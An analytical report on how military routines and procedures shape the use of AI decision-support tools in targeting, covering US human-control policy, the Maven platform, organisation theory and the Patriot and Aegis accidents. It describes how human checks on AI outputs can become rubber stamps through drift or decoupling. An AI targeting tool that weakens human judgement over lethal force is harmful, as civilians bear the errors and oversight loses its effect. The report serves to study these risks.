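# How military routines and standard procedures shape the use of AI decision-support tools

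## AI decision-support tools, targeting procedures and human-control policies

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that analyses data and gives people descriptions, predictions or recommendations, but does not itself release a weapon. Armed forces use these systems to search drone and satellite imagery for possible targets, rank the results and propose ways of attacking them. Governments that field them have promised, in directives, doctrine and public statements, that a person will make the decision to use force. Military organisations carry out that promise through intelligence cells, checklists, shift rotas and approval chains. Their staff do the same job hundreds of times, and their habits can depart from what the rules require. Whether such routines can make a human-control policy ineffective while it remains in force depends on how a military staff processes a target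 and on what the policy requires.

### What the software does, and how an autonomous weapon differs

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* takes a broad view of decision support. It covers tools that help people decide whom or what to attack, decide whom to detain and for how long, and anticipate what an adversary may do next. Some outputs only describe what is there, for example by classifying a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. Others recommend an action, for example by identifying the vehicle as an enemy tank with 85% confidence and listing long-range artillery as the best way to strike it. Older tools follow fixed rules and give the same output for the same input. Machine-learning tools compare new data with patterns from their training examples, which makes it harder for a user to work out why a tool produced a particular label.

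The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar matching its stored patterns fits this definition. Software that draws a box around the same radar on an analyst's screen is not an autonomous weapon, because people still have to choose the target and fire.

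The recognition algorithm may be identical in both cases, so the difference depends on what the person does with its output. The ICRC worries about systems that merge many analytical steps, each of which once involved a person, into a single output that the user can only accept or reject. It calls the result a "rubber stamp". Unclear terminology adds to the difficulty. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "autonomous" systems.

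### One target, from suspicion to assessment

Joint Publication 3-60, the US joint targeting doctrine, sets out the procedure US forces follow. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon approved a revised edition in April 2026 without announcing it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Outsiders therefore know the current targeting cycle only in outline, and its details may have changed.

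In a hypothetical case, a US headquarters wants to stop an enemy from firing missiles at ships. An analyst suspects that a warehouse beside a fishing port holds the missiles. There is a clinic across the road.

The work begins with target development, in which analysts open a file on the warehouse and record what it is, exactly where it stands, who uses it and what the enemy would lose if it were destroyed. AI plays a large part in this stage. In the Maven Smart System, the main US platform for such work, computer-vision models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video and mark them with a yellow box, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Analysts remain responsible for confirming the box's label, but they can now start from that label instead of first searching the footage and forming their own view.

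The file then goes to vetting, where intelligence staff, often from other agencies, check that the information behind it is accurate, including whether it identifies the right building, how old the imagery is and whether anything points to another use. The value of the check depends heavily on whether the checker has sources that the first analyst lacked. A shared platform can supply them by giving access to many sensors, and in the April 2026 doctrine, AI is expected to compare data from several platforms "to corroborate veracity of collected information". NDTV reports that some targeting experts also hope for automatic comparison with public maps, with the software flagging anomalies for a person to review. However, if the checker uses the same feed and label as the first analyst, the check will not catch an outdated entry.

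At validation, the staff decide, with a military lawyer's advice, whether the warehouse is a lawful military objective, whether attacking it serves the commander's aims and whether the rules of engagement allow it. They also search the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals, schools and places of worship, which includes the clinic but not the warehouse. Software can run that search and plot the entries on a map, but a school missing from the list looks like any other building on the screen. The ICRC considers it unlikely that anyone could meet the legal duty by relying on one system's output alone to decide that an object is a military objective.

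Staff next estimate civilian harm, a process US forces call collateral damage estimation. The method has five levels of increasing detail. Staff draw the reach of a weapon's effects around the aim point, and if no civilian or protected object lies inside, the estimate can end there. If a clinic lies inside, they try a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse, or another angle of attack. For example, the effects of a 2,000-pound bomb might reach the clinic when those of a 250-pound bomb would not. If no option avoids the clinic, they estimate casualties from the number of people likely to be inside at that hour, and the decision normally moves to a more senior commander. Computer models do much of this arithmetic, and the ICRC counts them among decision-support systems. Their results are only an input to the legal determination of whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to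 the military advantage. The ICRC holds that a human must make that determination.

A commander then approves or refuses the attack. The rules of engagement and the harm estimate determine how senior that commander must be. Maven can also propose and rank the aircraft or other assets within reach, which a user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then pick one and order the strike from the same screen. Planners and crew have their own duty under the law of war to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

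After the strike, staff judge whether the warehouse still functions, whether to strike again and whether civilians were harmed. They work from sensor feeds that Maven displays.

Some steps in the targeting cycle are more binding than others. The law of war requires staff to verify the target, take feasible precautions and weigh civilian harm in every attack, planned or improvised. The no-strike list and the method for estimating civilian harm rest on an instruction of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which binds the commands but leaves room for troops who are defending themselves. The rest of the cycle, including formal target development, vetting and assessment, rests more on joint doctrine, which is authoritative but which a commander may depart from when exceptional circumstances require it. Staff can spend days or weeks taking a warehouse through every step, but they compress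 the same steps into minutes when they find a missile launcher on the move, which makes formal vetting by outside agencies hard to fit in. The public rules require staff to make certain checks, but using AI for them is optional throughout the cycle.

### Rules of engagement, standard procedures and routines

Rules of engagement are orders from higher command that set when and against whom a unit may use force. For example, a rule might forbid any strike in a port district without a three-star general's approval. The unit cannot amend such a rule, and breaking it is disobedience.

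A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a written sequence of steps that a unit teaches and follows for a recurring task. For example, a targeting cell's SOP might require a second analyst to compare the file on a warehouse with imagery less than seven days old and initial a box. The unit's commander usually signs the SOP and can rewrite it within the limits set by higher orders and instructions.

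A routine is what the unit repeatedly does in practice. For example, the second analyst on the night shift might read the date that the software prints beside the target, see that it falls within seven days, and initial the box without opening the image. The SOP would be unchanged, and an inspector who collected only the forms would find every box initialled. A routine is not necessarily worse than the written procedure. Another shift might habitually telephone a regional specialist whom the SOP does not mention.

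### What the human-control policies require

The best-known US policy on human control is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its central sentence requires a design that lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that gives its operator a real chance to judge therefore complies with that sentence even if the operator never uses the chance. Other paragraphs govern conduct. People who authorise or operate these weapons must act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise the required judgement. But the directive's glossary does not define "appropriate levels", so an investigator has no minimum time, minimum information or required number of people to check against.

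It is also unclear how far the directive covers decision-support tools. It excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which on a plain reading leaves out targeting software that runs on a headquarters computer. But software tied closely enough to a particular missile battery might count as part of the battery, because the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with all the related equipment they need. The directive's glossary also classes weapon systems as semi-autonomous if they use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to operators and prioritise selected ones, provided that an operator keeps control over the choice of target.

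Classifying a platform like Maven as a semi-autonomous weapon system would still leave it exempt from the senior review that most new autonomous weapons must pass before development and again before fielding. Only the general duties on design, testing and training would apply. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right, and acknowledges that this would require a new definition. This suggests that the current policy text does not clearly cover such a platform.

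The targeting doctrine addresses decision support more directly. In the April 2026 edition, as NDTV quotes it, the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and commanders are responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever automated tool they use. Its chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and acknowledges that the force may one day have to adopt fully autonomous systems. That chapter concerns future systems and leaves the present requirement in place. When asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Good Morning America reports that President Trump gave a similar assurance in April 2026, telling *Time* magazine that a human would always make lethal decisions. These public commitments are broad and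 do not specify procedures for carrying them out.

The department also adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, under which its personnel will exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in developing and using it. A 2021 Pentagon memo added six tenets of responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of the tenets for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, pointed out that a memo is "not a department instruction". Her team surveyed ten officials on ten AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after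 deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, at ten projects out of more than 300, some at an early stage, and the survey concerned development, so it does not show how targeting staff behave.

The main international text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. It covers military AI in general, including decision-support tools. States that endorse it commit to training the people who use or approve these systems to understand the technology's limits, make "context-informed judgments" and counter automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. The declaration is not legally binding, and each state decides at which step, and with what information, a person must judge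 a target.

In January 2026, a Pentagon memo called for an "AI-first" force. On 5 June the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the previous administration's National Security Memorandum-25 on AI and its associated guidance. The new memorandum calls for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Its public text does not require a person to judge each use of force, though a classified annex was to follow. The memorandum also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that.

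The department does not appear to have published the update. Just Security still described it as pending in July, and the January 2023 version remains the latest public one. An unpublished revision is possible, given how quietly the targeting doctrine changed. Congress had not settled the matter either. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a committee approved rules in July, but these are not yet law. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that the annual defence bill, which usually carries such rules, was still unsettled in early December.

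### A test for override

Override occurs when a routine prevents a human-control policy from having any effect, even though nobody with the authority to change the policy has done so. A case must meet three conditions to count as override.

1. A written policy required a human judgement or check.
2. The practised routine omitted that judgement or check, or left it without effect.
3. Nobody with authority had changed the policy.

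A human-control requirement has to be specific enough that people can tell when it has been broken. They can check whether someone searched the no-strike list or whether a second analyst reviewed recent imagery. A breach of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is much harder to establish. The six tenets in the Pentagon's 2021 memo are harder still to breach, because they are recommendations that a project can ignore without disobeying anyone. Almost any practice can comply with a loosely worded policy, which is a weakness in the policy and not proof that the practice is sound.

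A skipped check usually leaves evidence, such as a missing entry or a step that no one on the shift can describe. It is harder to show that a check was performed but had no effect. Under the ICRC's conditions for real scrutiny, the person needs enough time, a way to compare the output with another source, an understanding of the tool's limits, and the practical ability to disregard the output. Where the routine removes these, the approval no longer controls anything. A low rejection rate does not show whether the check works, because a reviewer who rejects one proposal in a thousand may be inattentive or may have an excellent tool. Telling these apart requires knowing whether the reviewer caught the proposals that were wrong.

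Whether skipping a step breaks the rules depends partly on who may change the text that requires it. A cell's commander can drop a step that exists only in the cell's own SOP, but cannot waive the law of war or the Chairman's instruction. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review of autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need, and a project that skips the review under that waiver has followed the rules. Now that the president has put Directive 3000.09 on a yearly cycle, an investigator must also be careful to apply the text in force on the day of the strike. If a general knows about a shortcut and lets it continue, the case can still be an override, because silence does not amend a written policy, but much of the responsibility then moves up to the general.

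The warehouse cell, for example, meets the test if the night shift's habit of initialling the box without opening the image spreads to every shift while the SOP stays the same.

If all shifts open the image as the SOP requires, but one night a tired analyst opens a picture of the neighbouring building, compares it with the file and passes the target, that is an individual's error. The consequences may be terrible, but the unit's routine still contained the check, which would probably have worked the night before.

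Or suppose that the theatre commander, who has authority over the procedure, signs an order suspending the second look at imagery for thirty days so that the cell can handle more targets. As in the case of override, the analysts stop opening images, and the danger to the clinic across the road is the same. But here the policy itself has changed, and the order records who changed it.

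## What organisation theory says about routines and orders

In the warehouse example, the night shift stopped opening the satellite image although nobody had told them to stop. Political scientists and sociologists used mostly archives and accident files to explain this kind of behaviour long before headquarters had AI tools. They disagree about how often people follow a routine instead of an order, and later research has undermined some of their best-known examples.

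### Allison on the Cuban missile crisis

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, published the most influential account in a 1969 article and then in the book *Essence of Decision* (1971). He used three models to explain the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In Model I, the government is a single rational actor that picks the option that best serves its goals. In Model II, the organisational process model, government action is the output of large organisations that follow established procedures. In Model III, decisions result from bargaining among senior officials.

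Model II starts from the problem of coordination. Hundreds of people can act together reliably only if each knows their part in advance, so organisations write SOPs and combine them into rehearsed programmes, such as laying a blockade or bombing an airfield. An air force has a limited number of these programmes, each designed for a situation its planners thought likely, and its staff cannot invent and rehearse a new one in the middle of a crisis. A leader who gives an order is therefore choosing from a list that other people drew up earlier, and the details of how the order is carried out come mostly from the procedure. Allison concluded that the best guide to what an organisation will do tomorrow is what it is doing today.

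Procedures also affect what leaders know and when they know it. On 4 October, the committee that approved U-2 spy plane flights decided to send one over the western end of Cuba. The flight that photographed the Soviet missile sites did not take place until 14 October, because the State Department pressed for something less risky and the Air Force and the CIA argued over whose pilot should fly. Allison thought such a delay almost inevitable when a job does not clearly belong to one agency.

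Routine also shaped the planning of an air strike. President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured a "surgical" attack on the missile sites alone. The Air Force already had contingency plans for Cuba, and it proposed a much larger operation, with as many as 500 sorties against missile sites, storage depots, airports and the guns facing the US base at Guantánamo. Its planners had classed the missiles as "mobile" and concluded that only extensive bombing would be sure to destroy them. During the second week, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling the missiles took six days, and the smaller strike became an option again. By then Kennedy had announced a blockade. He had chosen without the option of a smaller strike because planners had applied a standard label, and the same could happen to a commander who picks from a ranked list on a screen.

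### Did the Navy ignore the president?

Allison's most striking example of the Navy following routine instead of an order was the blockade itself, which the administration called a quarantine. The British ambassador had suggested stopping Soviet ships closer to Cuba, to give the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev more time to think. According to the memoirs of Kennedy's circle, the president agreed at once, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, passed on the instruction over the Navy's protests. Allison used the place and time of the Navy's first boarding, of a freighter called the *Marcula*, to calculate that the destroyers must still have been on their original arc, 500 miles from Cape Maisí at the eastern tip of Cuba. He inferred that the Navy had not moved the line, and that Kennedy had probably let one or more Soviet ships through to compensate. He acknowledged that his reconstruction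 was partly speculative.

If Allison was right, the Navy had stuck to its plan against a direct presidential order. The Navy's chronology, published in the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, supports his calculation but gives a different reason for the distance. On 24 October the Atlantic commander set the line 500 miles from the cape to keep the destroyers out of range of the Soviet Il-28 bombers in Cuba. The Navy Department Library also records that Soviet merchant ships were still stopping at the 500-mile line on 31 October, so the line had not moved. But Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, says the president changed the distance from 800 miles to 500, in which case the Navy carried out his order. The Navy has a stake in how its conduct is recorded, and an oral instruction may not have been written down. Still, Allison's reading requires an order to come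 inside 500 miles, and his only evidence for one was other people's recollections.

The chronology also shows civilian leaders closely involved in operational detail. On 23 October McNamara went through the positions of merchant ships and submarines in the Navy's command centre, and that evening he asked which ships the Navy would intercept first. Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy, told him the plan and added that he did not intend to interfere further with the commanders at sea unless new intelligence arrived. McNamara had also asked for a procedure that proved dangerous. He wanted a signal that would tell a submerged Soviet submarine to surface, and a vice admiral suggested practice depth charges. The Navy later used depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), three officers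 on board voted on whether to fire a nuclear-tipped torpedo, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, voted no.

*Use of Naval Force in Crises* (Bouchard, 1988) sets a stricter standard for concluding that forces at sea departed from their leaders' strategy. An investigator has to find a cause and then show that the officers on the scene made different decisions from those the political leaders would have made. Bouchard lists seven possible causes: poor communications, impaired decision-making at the top, a fast tactical pace, ambiguous orders, orders that did not suit the tactical situation, bad standing guidance, and deliberate unauthorised action, which is the only one that amounts to disobedience. If Kennedy wanted the line at 500 miles, the blockade does not meet this standard.

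### Objections to the model

Other critics left the archives aside and attacked the logic. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, argue that Allison moved too quickly from simple procedures to simple, predictable behaviour. A chess player has only six kinds of piece, but the number of possible games is practically infinite. Even one fixed rule can produce a sequence that looks random. They take the formula

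x(next) = k · x · (1 − x)

with k = 3.7 and a starting value of 0.4. The following values are about 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and they never settle down. Large rulebooks are also hard to predict from, because two rules may apply to the same situation and an outsider cannot tell which one the staff will follow. A targeting cell might have one rule that calls for quick action against a fleeting target and another that calls for a second look at the imagery. Someone who has read both still does not know what the night shift will do.

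Bendor and Hammond also object that Allison undervalued routines. He measured organisations against a perfectly rational decision-maker, so their procedures looked like obstacles. Herbert Simon, whose work on administration was one of Allison's main sources, compared organisations with an ordinary person working alone and found that routines let people achieve far more than they could individually. Bendor and Hammond ask how the United States would have found the missiles or enforced a blockade if it had needed to invent every procedure on the spot. They also show how an organisation can be more reliable than its parts. If each of n independent teams succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If analysts vetting target files each catch 80% of the bad ones, two working independently would together catch 96%. But if both rely on the same software label,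 their mistakes will coincide and the figure could stay close to 80%.

In a 1992 article in *International Security*, David Welch found that SOPs had obstructed leaders during the missile crisis far less than Model II implies. On his reading, leaders could often get procedures changed once they took an interest in them. Two decades earlier, Stephen Krasner had made a related complaint in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, writing that the literature had come to portray the president as trapped by a permanent government. Krasner pointed out that presidents choose the heads of the large bureaucracies and pick people who share their values. Allison revised the book with Philip Zelikow in 1999, but Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition still did not explain the crisis and left some of the conceptual problems unsolved.

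A narrower version of the theory fits the evidence better. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (2019) gives four conditions that affect how much influence bureaucracies have. They have less in crises and in decisions to use force, because both attract a president's attention. They have more when officials are drafting or implementing a policy than when a leader is setting the agenda, and more when career staff rather than political appointees are in charge.

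In *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, Monten and Bennett (2010) found a similar division of influence. President George H. W. Bush dominated the big choices, including the decision to reverse Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The military services had more influence over how to carry them out, including which targets the air campaign should hit first.

AI-DSS are hard to classify under these conditions. Targeting is a use of force, which should favour the leaders, but it is also implementation that career staff repeat every day. A president may follow the first strike of a war minute by minute, but leaders at that level are unlikely to watch analysts initial target files once strikes have become routine.

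### Sagan: routines that continue during a crisis

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used near-accidents with US nuclear weapons to compare two schools of thought. High-reliability theorists hold that training, backup systems and a strong safety culture can make even very hazardous organisations safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. Sagan had expected the nuclear record to support the high-reliability theorists, but concluded that it fitted Perrow's theory better.

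One of his cases is the test launch of an Atlas intercontinental missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, which the Air Force had scheduled before the missile crisis. Inkstick's *How Vandenberg Became a One Stop Shop for Peace Activists* describes how Strategic Air Command took over the base's test silos when US forces went on alert and fitted nine missiles with nuclear warheads. The crew left the test equipment on the remaining Atlas and launched it over the Pacific at four in the morning on 26 October. Officials in Washington, who were monitoring the readiness of Soviet missiles in Cuba, did not know about the launch. Arms Control Wonk notes that the Soviet Union fortunately had no early-warning satellite in orbit at the time, and leaves open whether the base commander failed to see the connection or meant to send Moscow a message.

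Sagan found other routines that carried on in the same way. On 27 October a U-2 got lost near the North Pole and strayed into Soviet airspace during a scheduled flight to sample the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The US fighters that took off to meet it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, because the higher alert level had triggered a standing instruction to load them. The next morning, operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida because a technician was running a test tape that simulated such an attack.

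No routine overrode an order in these cases, because nobody had ordered the Air Force to stop test launches or sampling flights. The alert started some procedures and left all the others running, and somebody had to remember that a particular procedure existed in order to stop it. A target list compiled in peacetime could remain in use in wartime in the same way.

Because nuclear weapons have many layers of protection, such incidents seldom lead to disaster. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, observes that only one or two things went wrong in most past incidents, and that several would have to go wrong together to cause an accidental launch or explosion. Each failure still leaves fewer working safeguards, and because nothing bad follows, the people involved may not notice the loss.

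### Practical drift and the Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters and helicopters belonged to the same operation, Provide Comfort, which protected Iraq's Kurds and enforced a no-fly zone. An AWACS plane, a flying radar station whose crew directs other aircraft, was overhead to track them all. Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, reconstructed how this could happen in *Friendly Fire* (2000).

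When the operation began in 1991, its planners wrote one set of rules for everybody. Fighters would enter the zone first and sweep it with radar. Aircraft crossing from Turkey would change to the zone's radio frequency and to a different electronic identification code. The AWACS crew would control all aircraft.

For three years there was little trouble. The fighters flew high on a printed timetable, while the helicopters flew low through the valleys, landed at villages and changed their plans from hour to hour. The two groups rarely needed to coordinate, and each adjusted the rules to suit its own work. The Army helicopter crews regularly went in ahead of the fighters and kept the frequency and code they had used in Turkey. AWACS controllers, who often lost sight of helicopters behind mountains, got used to treating them as somebody else's responsibility. Each of these habits saved trouble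 and did no visible harm. Snook called this slow separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift".

On the morning of the shootdown, the Black Hawks entered the zone first, as usual. The F-15 pilots expected no friendly aircraft ahead of them, because the rules required fighters to enter first. Their radar picked up slow, low-flying contacts. They sent an electronic query and did not get the code that a friendly aircraft in the zone should have returned. A second type of query produced at most a momentary reply. They reported the contact to the AWACS, and a controller answered that his screen showed nothing at that position. When they reported it again a few minutes later, he confirmed a radar return but did not say what it was. One controller on the AWACS had been handling the Black Hawks and another, in the same cabin, was handling the fighters, but neither connected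 the Black Hawks with the fighters' radar contacts.

The pilots then flew past for a visual check. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks, which made them look somewhat like the Soviet-built Hind helicopters that Iraq flew. The lead pilot announced two Hinds. His wingman's reply meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the leader took it as agreement. The pilots fired about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

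Snook explains the shootdown by changes in how closely the units depended on each other. The planners had written rules for the worst day, when each unit's safety would depend on the others. On ordinary days the units hardly affected one another, and local shortcuts worked. When their actions became tightly linked again, each unit followed its own habits and assumed that the others were following the written rules. Once practice had drifted from those rules, the fighters-first rule was more dangerous than no rule would have been, because the F-15 pilots relied on it and the helicopter crews did not follow it.

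The case gives a mixed result on the three-part test for override. The pilots followed the rule requiring them to identify the aircraft by eye but got it wrong, which was an individual error. Drift had disabled the checks that should have caught the error: the code, the shared frequency and the controller. Some of the departures from the rules may not have been drift in the strict sense, since staff officers knew that helicopters went in early and let it continue. Snook also worked backwards from a single accident, which cannot show how often drift does harm, since many units presumably drift for years without one.

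### Decoupling and the Minuteman launch codes

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a different way for a rule to lose its effect. In a 1977 article on formal structure as "myth and ceremony", they argued that organisations adopt many of their rules and offices because outsiders expect them. A hospital or school that lacked them would lose trust and funding. But the expected rules may get in the way of the work or contradict each other, so the organisation keeps them on paper and lets its staff work as they see fit, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. In schools, their main case, administrators keep careful records of teachers' certificates and pupils' grades but seldom inspect what happens in the classroom. Close inspection would expose the gap between the rules and the work, so managers and staff avoid it and trust in one another's good faith.

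Decoupling can begin the day a rule arrives, whereas drift takes time. A drifting unit also tends to let its paperwork lapse along with the practice, while a decoupled unit keeps its records in excellent order.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and expert on nuclear command, described what would be an extreme example. In the 1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had pressed for locks on the Minuteman missiles, so that crews could not launch them without an eight-digit code from higher authority. Blair wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had installed the locks but, fearing delay in a war, had set the codes to eight zeros and kept them there until 1977. According to him, the launch checklist told crews to make sure the dials showed only zeros. McNamara was outraged when Blair told him about this that year.

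In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman missile.

Blair's testimony is first-hand, since he served in the launch centres in the early 1970s, but he published it thirty years later. The Air Force has the records but also a reputation to protect, and it denied using one particular code without showing what the real ones were. The claim is therefore unproven. If Blair was right, a command installed the lock that civilians had demanded but made sure it would stop nobody. That would count as override if McNamara had put the requirement in writing, because the command's authority to choose the digits would not have included authority to cancel the safeguard.

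### Posen on what services want

Strategic Air Command had reason to dislike the locks because its job was to launch quickly. Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, built a theory around such motives in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), which compares France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. He held that armed services want size, wealth and independence, and dislike uncertainty. As a result, he argued, they tend to prefer offensive doctrines, which justify larger forces and let them plan on their own terms, and they resist changing a doctrine until defeat or civilians force them to.

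The Royal Air Force of the 1930s, for example, wanted bombers. Late in 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister responsible for coordinating defence, shifted the priority to fighters against the wishes of the Air Staff, and in 1940 the fighters won the Battle of Britain. This supports Posen's account of what services want, but it also shows a civilian overruling a service. Posen concluded that the balance of power among states explained his cases somewhat better than organisational interest did, because governments that feel threatened start to supervise their armed forces.

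Monten and Bennett found that US services in and around the Gulf War favoured the weapons and roles that fitted their shared beliefs about their purpose, even where other choices would have brought in more money. Marine officers pushed for an amphibious landing despite the likelihood of heavy casualties, and Air Force officers played down support for ground troops. An organisation's stake in an AI tool may therefore be status or professional identity as much as budget. The same question arises about the offices behind the Maven Smart System.

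War on the Rocks draws on the political scientist Michael Horowitz to distinguish tools that disrupt military careers from those that do not, which helps explain why some meet more resistance. Software that sorts surveillance footage threatens few careers, whereas autonomous battle management could replace the people who now run battles. Horowitz's example of a disruptive technology is the X-47B, an experimental drone that the Navy declined to turn into a regular programme. Most AI-DSS speed up a job without replacing the person who does it, so the services have less reason to oppose them. An office that gains from a tool's output also has little incentive to ask how carefully people check it.

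### Predictions about AI decision support

If these mechanisms operate in targeting staffs that use AI-DSS, particular cases should show it, and some findings would count against them.

1. Staff will fit a new tool into the procedure they already have. A leader's promise that humans will decide will change their work only where someone turns it into an SOP, a training course or a post. Allison's model would be in trouble if practice changed soon after a speech or directive with nothing of this kind in between.

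2. Lists, database entries and automated jobs from before a war will carry over into it unless someone has the specific task of reviewing them. This follows from Sagan's cases. A unit that stopped to recheck its old files on its own initiative would be a counterexample.

3. If practical drift is at work, checks will shrink gradually, and fastest where the workload is heavy and the tool has recently been right. Early files should show more checking than later ones. If a check disappeared overnight, an order or a change in the software would be a likelier cause. If it survived months of heavy use, drift did not occur.

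4. Where auditors look only at forms, the forms will stay complete while the time spent on each target falls. To test for decoupling, an inspector could take a sample of approved targets and repeat the work. If the repeated checks turn up no more errors than the originals did, the records are probably honest.

5. A check will weaken first where it costs a unit something that its superiors reward, such as the number of targets it produces. It will last longer where an office owes its staff or standing to it. Posen's argument fails if costly checks survive and cheap ones lapse, with no outside pressure to explain the difference.

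6. Routine may also protect human control. Analysts who have practised a second look at the imagery for years, with their own sources and the time to use them, may go on doing it after a new tool makes it seem unnecessary, and even after a commander hints that they should hurry. Simon's view of habit leads to this prediction, as does the arithmetic of independent checks in Bendor and Hammond. The evidence against it would be a well-drilled check that vanished within days of a tool's arrival. A check that survived only on paper would not support it either.

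Krasner and Welch offer the rival explanation for all six. They argue that practice follows what leaders want when leaders care enough to look. For example, a commander might set a quota expecting staff to skip a check to meet it. To rule that out, an investigator needs the orders as well as the logbooks, and armed forces usually keep both secret.

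## Accident investigations of Patriot and Aegis

Accidents pushed the US government into publishing some of its military records on two air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

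Patriot and Aegis both used fixed rules rather than machine learning. Both could fire without a human command, so they went beyond decision support in the strict sense. But in some modes, the computer labelled a track and a person decided whether to fire. The operator then had much the same task as an analyst who sees a software label on a warehouse, but far less time.

### Who identifies the target and who fires

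*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that Patriot and Aegis have very similar modes. In manual identification, an operator labels a track as friendly, unknown or hostile after considering its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that an aircraft's transponder answers automatically. In automatic identification, the computer assigns the label by applying preset rules to the same data.

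Firing can be set to semi-automatic or automatic. In semi-automatic engagement, the computer picks out threatening tracks and a person orders the launch. In automatic engagement, the computer launches at any track that meets preset conditions unless a person stops it. An Aegis crew can also switch on individual rules, such as one that sends an IFF query to every track inside a chosen area. How much work is left to the people on watch therefore depends heavily on their standing orders.

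### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not respond to the identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The battery's crew believed a missile was heading for them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

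The inquiry criticised the classification rules because they described anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the few types Iraq might have had. The crew had completed their training, but it had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace than other batteries did.

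Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. About a week after that, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot.

The public evidence on the F/A-18 is thinner. In *Machine Failing*, which reviews all three incidents, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, links the F/A-18 shootdown to "ghost tracks". When several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. This explanation rests partly on an analysis by Theodore Postol of MIT, who called the analysis an informed guess in its title.

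The Army's 2002 manual made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time. But Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, which left the final decision to a person, and that the person approved the engagement of a track the computer had wrongly identified. They do not say which incidents these were.

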